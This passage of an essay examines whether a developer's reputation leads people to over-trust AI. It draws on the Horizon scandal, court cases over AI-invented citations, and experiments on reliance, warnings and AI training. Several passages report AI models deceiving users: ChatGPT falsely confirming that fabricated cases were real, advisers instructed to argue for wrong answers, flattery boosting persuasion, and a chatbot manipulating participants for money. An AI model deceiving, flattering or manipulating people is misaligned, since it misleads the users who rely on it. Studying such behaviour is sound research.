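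The subpostmasters knew that their accounts didn't add up, but they couldn't test the software. Fujitsu kept the records of known errors, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely. A change in the law made this worse. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer's records had to show that it had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and the courts returned to presuming that a computer works properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Defendants then had to find that evidence, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of it.

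In 2019, 555 subpostmasters finally had the system properly tested in a civil case, *Bates v Post Office*. Mr Justice Fraser, who had seen Fujitsu's error records, found that the original version of Horizon was not "remotely robust" and that its bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024. That law did not change the presumption about computers, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it.

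I think Horizon is mostly not an example of misplaced trust in a large vendor. Sir Wyn Williams, who led the public inquiry, concluded in 2025 that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors. Managers who knew about the errors and kept quiet weren't deferring to Fujitsu. Jurors may well have deferred, but probably to the Post Office and to computers in general. There is better evidence that the Post Office itself discouraged checking. After a jury convicted the subpostmaster Seema Misra in 2010, one of the Post Office's lawyers wrote that he hoped her case would dissuade other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

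### Did reputation discourage checking?

Buyers can end up with a faulty product from a reputable vendor even if the vendor's reputation did not deter them from testing it. They may have lacked the money for a test or access to the data. They may also have tested the product, found the faults and bought it anyway because the alternatives were worse.

Famous failures are also a biased sample. Suppose a fifth of products are bad, whoever makes them, and researchers test 40 of the 50 products from large vendors but only 10 of the 500 from small ones. On average, they would expose eight bad products from large vendors and two from small ones. Another 98 bad products from small vendors would go unnoticed, so people who read about the failures might wrongly conclude that large vendors are the main problem.

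Reputation may even attract checks. Researchers chose to study Epic's model because so many hospitals used it, and several other teams tested it after the Michigan study. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside researchers measured AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version. An obscure company's model might never have been tested this much. But these tests came after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model, so reputation could still have discouraged checking when buyers most needed it.

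A researcher could check whether reputation matters by comparing how often buyers test similar products from famous and unknown vendors. Surveys like the one Huang and colleagues used already record who developed a hospital's models and whether the hospital evaluated them. The comparison would have to account for hospital size, because large hospitals are probably more likely both to buy from a leading vendor and to employ people who can test a model. An experiment would be more convincing. The researcher could give purchasing officers the same proposal under different company names and ask whether they would require a trial first.

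### Who answers for the error?

Choosing a famous vendor may protect a manager inside her organisation, but courts have mostly held responsible whoever passed on the AI's answer.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian tribunal case, a man had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died, and it wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own actions. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. Customers who rely on a company's chatbot for that company's rules therefore have some legal protection, at least in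 this tribunal.

Professionals get much less sympathy. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real. It replied that they were, and that he could find them in reputable databases such as LexisNexis and Westlaw, which he could have checked. In June 2023 the judge ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. The judge did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool, but said they had to make sure their filings were accurate.

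Lawyers who use well-known legal tools can still file false citations, as happened in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case. A lawyer prepared an outline with Google's Gemini and two Thomson Reuters tools, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. He sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who didn't know he had used AI and put the material into a brief without checking it. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. The court's special master ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000. It isn't clear which tool made the mistakes, but the colleagues apparently assumed that someone else had checked the material.

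Courts elsewhere have taken a similar view. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 case in British Columbia in which a lawyer had to pay costs and audit all her files, and a 2025 case in which an Ontario judge ordered a lawyer to explain why she shouldn't be held in contempt. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned lawyers that citing invented cases could lead to contempt proceedings, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such citations. Blanchard and colleagues say courts treat these errors as failures of professional verification, not as excusable faults in a tool, and cite a December 2025 federal case from Oregon as an example. People have kept filing invented material despite the threat of sanctions, and by 14 May 2026 Charlotin's database contained 1,434 cases from around the world.

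Vendors can also be liable for what they claim. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order fining DoNotPay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. A month earlier, the commission had settled with Evolv, whose AI security scanner, sold as a weapons detector, had failed to detect handguns. Evolv had commissioned a report on the scanner and removed the negative findings, so even a buyer who asked to see a test could have been misled.

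## Do people learn when to doubt an AI by using it?

Someone who first trusts a chatbot because of the company behind it might learn to be more careful as she keeps using it, and the company's name should then matter less to her. But she can only learn this if she finds out which answers were wrong.

### Five conversations with a good or bad adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people adjust to a chatbot's record. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. Students in a trial run got only 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and could change their answers afterwards.

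In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. On the first four questions, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. Some experiments also had a "mixed" adviser that was right half the time. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. The instructions warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

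The 123 students in the first experiment saw the right answer after each conversation, and the 128 in the second never did. In both, the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to see the right answers or not. Half of the students talked with the adviser, and the rest saw only a one-line hint. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so on that question the adviser always argued for a wrong answer.

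The table shows how often students who talked with the adviser switched to its answer on the fifth question.

| | Helpful adviser so far | Unhelpful adviser so far |
|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to how persuasive the adviser was. The unhelpful adviser's lead in the last row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.351), so it isn't evidence that people prefer bad advice. Feedback made a large difference, but unsure students still followed an adviser 61% of the time after seeing it give four wrong answers. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so many of them seem to have distrusted the adviser and followed it anyway.

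The 67% in the third row is in one sense a bad result, because these students gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of when an adviser with a perfect record told them to. Only 38% did so without feedback. Jones and colleagues don't test that difference separately, but with about 50 students in each group it is probably too large to be chance. Feedback taught students how reliable the adviser had been, but didn't help them spot its first mistake.

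Students could sometimes spot wrong answers by themselves. On the early questions in the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 83% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong (a d′ of about 0.9). Yet the students who had resisted some of the bad adviser's wrong answers still followed it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

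This ability also depended on how confident people were in their own answer. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to switch to a right answer than to a wrong one. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. People usually ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, so they are likely to be in the second group.

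The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave feedback to everyone who received advice. In the first conversation, before the advisers had a record, GPT-5 changed people's minds in 83% of disagreements, and human advisers did so in 50%. On the last question, GPT-5's rate was 90% after four right answers and 55% after a mixed record, while the rates for human advisers were 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained.

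These conditions were unusual. The models argued for wrong answers on purpose, participants earned nothing extra for being right, and all five conversations took place in one session. Somebody who uses a chatbot for months has more chances to discover its mistakes, but may still see few because most of its answers are probably right.

### What this implies for a developer's reputation

Jones and colleagues never named or varied the developer, so the claim that a reputation would survive in the same way is an inference. Suppose a user is 95% sure that a famous company's chatbot is right 95% of the time, and gives a 5% chance to its being right only half the time. If she learns that one of its answers was wrong, her confidence that it is the more accurate kind of system should fall to about 66%. A second error should lower it to 16%.

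Two errors would be enough to overturn a very strong reputation, but if she never checks those two answers, she will still be 95% sure. When nobody checks the answers, a reputation, good or bad, can last whether or not the system deserves it.

The inference could fail if a famous name changes how people react to errors. They might excuse a respected company's first mistake as bad luck, or they might be more disappointed by it. Initial trust may also matter less than the example assumes. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 computing students 14 programming problems and a chatbot whose suggestions were wrong on six. Students who trusted AI more beforehand didn't follow significantly more of the wrong suggestions. But with only 50 students, a correlation weaker than about 0.28 wouldn't have been significant.

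Students who followed more wrong suggestions trusted the chatbot more afterwards (a correlation of 0.44) and were more satisfied with it (0.35). Pitts and colleagues suggest a "false-confidence loop", in which accepting an unnoticed error makes people trust the system more and check it less. The correlations can't establish this, because some students may have followed the chatbot more because they came to trust it during the task. Either way, a developer can't assume that satisfied users got accurate answers.

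### How often users question an answer

People may be more careful outside the laboratory, where they care about the answers. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 exchanges, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have them recorded.

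In 368,644 of these exchanges, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort the users' responses into three groups. Users were "checking" if they asked for evidence or confirmation, "challenging" if they disputed the answer, and "accepting" if they carried on without doing either. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

The answers gave users little to check. Using software, Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Both figures are rough. The software searched for set phrases, and a person who reviewed a small sample of its matches found that about a third were wrong, so the share that appealed to an authority may be closer to 21%. The collections had also lost some sources. About 40% of the answers from the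 search engine Perplexity that seemed to cite something had no surviving source, so some users may have seen links that are missing from the records.

Users did not necessarily defer to the other 71.3% of answers. Someone who checked the answer in another tab or with a doctor, or who already knew it, would count as accepting it if her next message moved on. The data also leave out any answer that the user never replied to, so Gaudreau, who asked Meta AI about a telephone number, would be missing if he had stopped typing and picked up the phone.

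The records also don't show which answers were wrong. If the answers users questioned were mostly wrong ones, 28.7% could be enough, but if they questioned answers at random, they would miss most of the errors. Asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking too, even though the user is only asking the same system again.

There is little sign in the records that questioning one answer gets people into the habit of checking. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, but some conversations contain much more questioning than others. In a tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned about 70% of the answers or more. When Biswas and Lin accounted for this by comparing exchanges within the same conversation, the difference ranged from about −3 to +8 points, depending on the method and the length of the conversation. They didn't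 study whether people develop the habit over months.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

If users seldom learn later whether an answer was right, the answer itself could include more information to help them judge it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 Americans and an invented chatbot called Theta. They told every participant that Theta used technology similar to ChatGPT's, so any reputation it borrowed from ChatGPT was the same for all of them.

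Each participant answered eight factual questions with Theta's help. Theta was right on four and wrong on four, and participants never learned which. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The table adds d′, with accepted right answers counted as hits.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
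| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. With sources alone, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but they still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

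One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still ended up with the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that difference may be because people who click are more careful anyway. Sources also made people more confident in their answers when Theta was wrong, raising their average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7 when there was no explanation. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and invented or irrelevant ones would presumably help less.

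Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation didn't contradict itself. They still accepted them 70% of the time when it did, even though they could have disproved those answers with the figures in front of them. The contradictions were accidental, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways too.

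Arguing with the chatbot doesn't seem to help much either. In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then return to the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain its confidence or telling it to try again. People changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models arguing for a wrong answer conceded only 11% of the time when the user initially disagreed.

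### Expressions of uncertainty

A chatbot's answers can also include warnings that they may be wrong. Kim and colleagues review several experiments on highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer or adding phrases of doubt. They report that some kinds of warning helped people rely on the answers appropriately, while others didn't.

In real conversations, the link between hedging and checking is weak. Biswas and Lin found that when an answer contained uncertain language, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher and the ratio of challenging to accepting 4% higher. The pattern was clearer in requests for technical help, where uncertain answers went with more checking but less challenging. Perhaps those users took the hedge as a reason to investigate. But people may also get more hedged answers when they ask harder questions, which they would want to check anyway.

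A hedge, like an untraceable citation, is a useful warning sign only if it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Biswas and Lin detected uncertain language in 62% of answers from xAI's chatbot Grok. If a chatbot hedged in 62 of 100 answers, including all 10 that were wrong, only 16% of the hedged answers would be wrong. If it instead hedged in 12 answers, including eight of the 10 wrong ones, two thirds of the hedged answers would be wrong. Two errors would then carry no hedge, but users would have much more reason to check the answers that did.

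### What developers say they want

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic wants users to be able to "trust and rely on" Claude, but it explains this mainly as an assurance that nobody will turn Claude against their basic interests. A chatbot could meet that standard and still get a date wrong. Anthropic also accepts that people will rely on AI for information, as they do on a doctor or an encyclopedia, but it wants their trust to depend on whether the AI is reliable.

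Anthropic also asks Claude to avoid unnecessary warnings, disclaimers and caveats. A warning on every answer can't help a user decide which answers to check, so leaving out the unnecessary ones doesn't necessarily encourage too much trust. But deciding which caveats are necessary is difficult, because it requires some estimate of where the model is likely to be wrong.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi, the February 2025 version told models to express uncertainty and avoid sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them just to please them.

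Flattery may make an AI more persuasive. Jones and colleagues found that an AI adviser that flattered the user in its first message was more likely to persuade them, though the researchers didn't assign flattery at random. Removing flattery may not be enough to prevent this persuasion. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, and was still very persuasive.

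Both documents describe the companies' goals. Finding out whether the models express doubt in the right places requires comparing where they hedge with where they are wrong.

### "A company this rich can't be wrong"

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and the chatbot answers yes. Her colleague doubts the answer, but she tells the chatbot that he must be mistaken, because a company that has spent billions on its models can't get such a simple fact wrong.

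It would be unhelpful for the chatbot to thank her and mention how much text it learned from. A standard reminder that AI can make mistakes would be true, but it would apply equally to every answer. A better reply would be something like this:

"You can't judge this answer by the company's budget, and I think I got it wrong. Brazil has about 213 million people and South America has about 430 million, so Brazil's share is roughly half. You can look up both figures in the United Nations' population estimates. If Brazil's share there is above 67%, your colleague is mistaken."

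The user only has to look up two numbers and divide one by the other, and the reply specifies which result would prove her right. Once she has done the division, the company's spending hardly matters.

She should still look the figures up, because a chatbot can get details wrong even when its conclusion is right. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, one question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. GPT-5 argued for the correct answer but repeatedly got the height of Mount Everest wrong. In one case, it said Everest would be about 0.15 millimetres tall instead of about 0.04, an error that anyone who only followed the argument would have missed.

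No one has yet tested whether a reply like this would persuade people to check. Few of Kim and colleagues' participants opened sources that were one click away, and a user who already admires the company may take an honest correction as further proof that its chatbot is trustworthy.

### When people give up on an algorithm instead

A well-known 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues seems to contradict all this. It reported that people who see an algorithm make mistakes often stop using it, even when it is more accurate than the human alternative, a pattern the researchers called algorithm aversion. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarises the pattern as people punishing an algorithm more harshly than a human adviser for even minor mistakes. If so, the danger is that people will trust AI too little.

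Anthis and colleagues tested how people react to errors by a generative AI tool. They showed 577 Americans ten of the tool's attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool, and could win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

| Errors seen | Average bid | Bid that would break even at the same error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
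| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People who had seen more errors bid less, but they didn't abandon the tool. Going from one error to five should have lowered the break-even bid by 20 cents, but actual bids fell by only six. The low bids after one error suggest underreliance, though some participants may have doubted their ability to write the tool's instructions, as the task required, or disliked gambling. Anthis and colleagues expected mistakes on easy diagrams to discourage people more than mistakes on hard ones, but found no significant difference in the bids.

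These results are compatible with those of Jones and colleagues, because the most important factor is whether people know that an error has occurred. Anthis and colleagues' participants saw every failed diagram and then a summary of the error rate. Jones and colleagues' participants kept following a bad adviser as readily as a good one only when nobody told them it was wrong, and they relied on it less when they were shown the right answers. Their fourth experiment even found something like algorithm aversion, since a mixed record hurt GPT-5 much more than it hurt human advisers.

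People's confidence in their own answers also affects whether they defer to an AI. Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with an AI mostly kept their own answer, even when the AI was right, and Jones and colleagues found that more confident people were harder to persuade. An experienced accountant who has caught a chatbot in one mistake may therefore ignore its advice even when it is good. A new colleague may accept bad advice from the same chatbot because she has no answer of her own and never learns whether the advice was right.

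Seeing an AI make errors can correct trust based on its developer's reputation, but people can also overreact. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 answers, so people who abandon a system after its first confirmed error will often abandon a good one. To judge it fairly, they also need to count the answers that turned out to be right.

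## Do warnings and AI courses make better reviewers?

Outside experiments, people rarely have someone to tell them which of a chatbot's answers were wrong. It is much easier to warn them that AI makes mistakes, in a line of text under the chat window or in a course on how these systems work. But people who have been warned still have to suspect a particular answer, check it and find the error.

In their review of research on AI errors, Blanchard and colleagues divide this process into three parts. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking it against at least one other source. Reliance is whether the answer affects the person's decision. Any of these can occur without the others. A clerk may suspect that a chatbot has the refund policy wrong but use its answer anyway because a customer is waiting. Her colleague may look the policy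 up, find an outdated copy and wrongly conclude that the chatbot was right. Because checks can fail in this way, Blanchard and colleagues count attempted and successful verification separately. Somebody who dislikes chatbots may reject the answer without finding anything wrong with it.

Warnings and courses mostly aim to make people more sceptical, but researchers mostly measure reliance. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies, all of which examine reliance, while six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. So when a warning has no effect on reliance, we usually can't tell whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. A more noticeable warning would help only if people had ignored the first one. A fall in reliance is also ambiguous, because people may be rejecting right answers along with wrong ones.

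### General warnings

A general warning is the easiest measure for an organisation to adopt, but Blanchard and colleagues find that it has the weakest and most mixed effects. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's standard warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three patient descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

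The warning made no detectable difference. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with it and 15.3% without it. But the estimate is imprecise, and the confidence interval is compatible with the warning lowering the rate to about 8% or raising it to about 32%.

This experiment couldn't measure discrimination, the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, because Kıyak and colleagues deliberately wrote cases with signs of both diagnoses. Neither switching diagnoses nor refusing to switch was an error. Among the students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others. The difference could be a sign of more careful thought, but it could also be due to chance (p = 0.059).

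Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students trusted ChatGPT too little for a warning to lower their reliance much. They point out that the average weight of advice was 0.15, half the 0.30 average in earlier research on advice-taking. But with only two options, a student either ignores the advice or adopts it completely, so 0.15 is apparently just the switching rate again. It may not be comparable with results from studies in which people adjusted a numerical estimate. Still, these students kept their own answer about 85% of the time. A warning might have more effect on people who rely heavily on chatbots or who have no answer of their own.

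Other studies in the review did find effects, but mostly on people's general suspicion of AI. Spearing and colleagues tried to discredit AI as a source before people read misinformation that an AI had written. People became more sceptical of AI in general, but the misinformation still influenced them just as much. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic puzzles and numerical estimates. They tested a permanent disclaimer, highlights on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. In some versions, people became more confident after making poor decisions about when to rely on the model.

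This is roughly what one would expect, because a warning on every answer doesn't show people which ones to reject. It could still help them tell right answers from wrong ones by prompting them to check another source, but only if one is available and they can understand it.

A developer's warning may also affect what people think of the developer. Someone who reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes" could conclude that OpenAI is honest and trust its chatbot more. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people who thought about a seller's tactics found the seller more credible, because the tactics seemed credible. They say nobody has studied whether users see AI disclaimers as sincere or manipulative.

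### A lesson in prompting

In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4 (OpenAI's most capable model at the time), and some used GPT-4 after an overview of prompt engineering, or how to write good instructions for a model. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a product, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

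The researchers also chose one task that GPT-4 would handle badly. Consultants had to recommend a brand strategy using interview comments and financial data. Of those without AI, 84.5% gave the right recommendation, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview.

The consultants who had received some training did worst, but the overview itself may not have done harm. If half the consultants did this task and were evenly divided among the three groups, each group had about 126 people. Even if the overview had no effect, a gap as large as the 10.6 points between the two GPT-4 groups would then arise by chance about 8% of the time. The gap between either group and the consultants without AI would be much less likely to arise by chance.

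Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". That could explain why GPT-4 lowered accuracy, but not why the overview lowered it further. Perhaps better instructions produced more convincing wrong answers, or people who had just learned to use the tool were more confident they were using it well. The overview taught people to get more out of GPT-4, not to review what it wrote, so this result is weak evidence against courses that do teach reviewing.

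The brand strategy task measured overreliance, but not whether consultants could tell GPT-4's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Because GPT-4 tended to get the task wrong, a consultant who rejected everything it wrote would have looked like a good reviewer. On the tasks that suited GPT-4, the same consultant would have lost most of the benefit of using it.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

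A randomised trial in Pakistan tested people with much more training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had each completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual sources. Half the doctors received unmodified recommendations, while the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

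Three doctors who didn't know which group each answer came from then scored the reasoning. They considered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unmodified recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

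These averages cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the scores of the doctors who saw the errors may have fallen further.

The researchers conclude that flawed advice caused automation bias even in doctors with AI training. According to Veeva's *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, they planned to treat a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger bias. But a gap would appear even if no doctor believed any of the errors. Suppose a doctor would score 60% on a difficult case working alone and 85% with a correct recommendation. If she receives a wrong recommendation, recognises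 the error and ignores it, she will still score 25 points lower than with a correct one, because she had no useful help.

The trial would have needed a group without ChatGPT to separate the effect of losing its help from the effect of deferring to its errors. The consulting experiment had such a group, and people with GPT-4 did worse than people without it, so the AI's mistakes clearly did some harm. Some of the doctors in Pakistan probably accepted errors too, but we can't tell from the scores how many did.

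They don't tell us whether the course helped either, because every doctor had taken one. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points as well, or 30. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan, also recruited only people with AI training, so it has the same limitation. The later trial was also small. (Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover.)

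To test the training, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course now or later, then count how many right and wrong recommendations each group accepted.

### Warnings about particular cases

Another trial with AI-trained doctors suggests that a warning can help if it distinguishes between answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors judged six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of the recommendation for each patient, shown with a colour-coded traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families.

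Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This comparison is fairer to the doctors than the earlier trial's, because both groups received the same errors. The higher score also shows that the doctors could still improve after their AI training.

The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the test result, but the traffic light probably accounted for most of the improvement, because the test result was the same for every case and so couldn't point to any particular error. The light showed the doctors where to look, so their higher scores don't mean that they became better reviewers. They may have deferred less to ChatGPT and more to the three models behind the light. If those models all missed an error, the light would be green, and a doctor who had learned to trust it might check less than before.

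### Playing the part of a model

Some researchers think that people would resist AI better if they understood how it produces text. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Train Yourself as an LLM* with LLMimic, a 15-minute online tutorial in which people play a language model in training. Players first predict the next piece of a text, then answer questions by imitating examples, and finally choose between acceptable answers to earn a reward. A wrong choice raises their "loss", the number that training is meant to reduce, and short notes explain ideas such as hallucination.

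Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 American adults to this tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked with a chatbot that tried to influence them. It asked some participants to donate to the charity Save the Children, tried by any means to get money out of others, and steered the rest towards "featured" hotels in New York.

People who had played LLMimic scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire, averaging 55.2 compared with 51.4 on a scale from 10 to 70. They also had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot urged. If half of the people who watched the video did so, about 37% of those who played LLMimic would. This result only just reached significance (p = 0.045), so the true effect could be much smaller.

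Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, perhaps because both the tutorial and the video discussed AI's limitations. Fan and colleagues also found that neither trust nor AI literacy, as their questionnaires measured them, explained why the LLMimic group was harder to persuade. Measuring only trust would have suggested that the tutorial worked no better than the video. The literacy scores alone would have made the tutorial look successful, but they didn't predict whether the chatbot persuaded people.

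It is unclear what did make the difference. The tutorial included examples of manipulation, and people wrote persuasive messages, so they may just have learned to recognise persuasion. That would be useful, but it wouldn't necessarily help them notice a wrong date in a neutral paragraph.

The closest equivalent to discrimination here would be refusing the swindler while still listening to the charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial lowered persuasion in all three scenarios and seems to build general resistance, but they see some signs of better judgement in the amounts people paid. Among those who gave anything, LLMimic players gave more to the charity than the others ($72 compared with $63) and less to the swindler ($43 compared with $61).

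I don't find this very convincing. Only about a third of the people who had watched the video paid the swindler anything, so their average comes from perhaps a dozen people, and everyone knew no real money would change hands. If anything, the hotel scenario points the other way. Fan and colleagues classed it as ethical persuasion, and people who had played LLMimic rated its chatbot as more truthful than the other participants did. But when the researchers used a language model to label the chatbot's tactics, the most common were biased information and claims of scarcity. A tutorial that taught people to spot manipulation should probably have lowered their opinion of the chatbot.

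The "machines" video that Chen and colleagues tested was less than five minutes long and made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. Spotting a contradiction resembles reviewing more than resisting a request for money does, but most wrong answers don't contradict themselves.

### Judging one's own work

A reviewer also needs to know how well she is reviewing. If she thinks she has caught nearly every error, she will stop looking. A course might help her judge this more accurately, or it might just make her more confident.

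Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, studied 185 second-year medical students who attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a patient, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, said the AI influenced them more than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that the students didn't seem able to tell helpful from harmful influence.

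The ratings don't fully support that conclusion. A student who followed the chatbot to a worse answer and reported a strong influence was right about the influence. To find out whether she knew the chatbot had made her answer worse, the researchers would have had to ask whether she thought her second ranking was better than her first. The results do show that 26 students moved to a worse answer soon after a lecture on AI's limitations. There was no group without the lecture, so the lecture may still have prevented some mistakes.

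In the LLMimic experiment, people rated themselves higher on several skills after the tutorial, including choosing a tool to program an AI, even though the tutorial was about how models learn. They may have learned something relevant to that skill, or 15 minutes of playing the role of a model may have made AI in general feel more familiar. Most of this research measures AI literacy through self-ratings, which can't distinguish knowledge from confidence.

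Confidence seems to affect how carefully people think. Blanchard and colleagues cite a survey in which office workers who were more confident in generative AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability at the task reported more. A course that mainly makes people comfortable with AI could therefore lead them to check its work less. But the survey can't show whether the confidence or the difference in critical thinking came first, and some of these workers may have had good reason to be confident in the AI.

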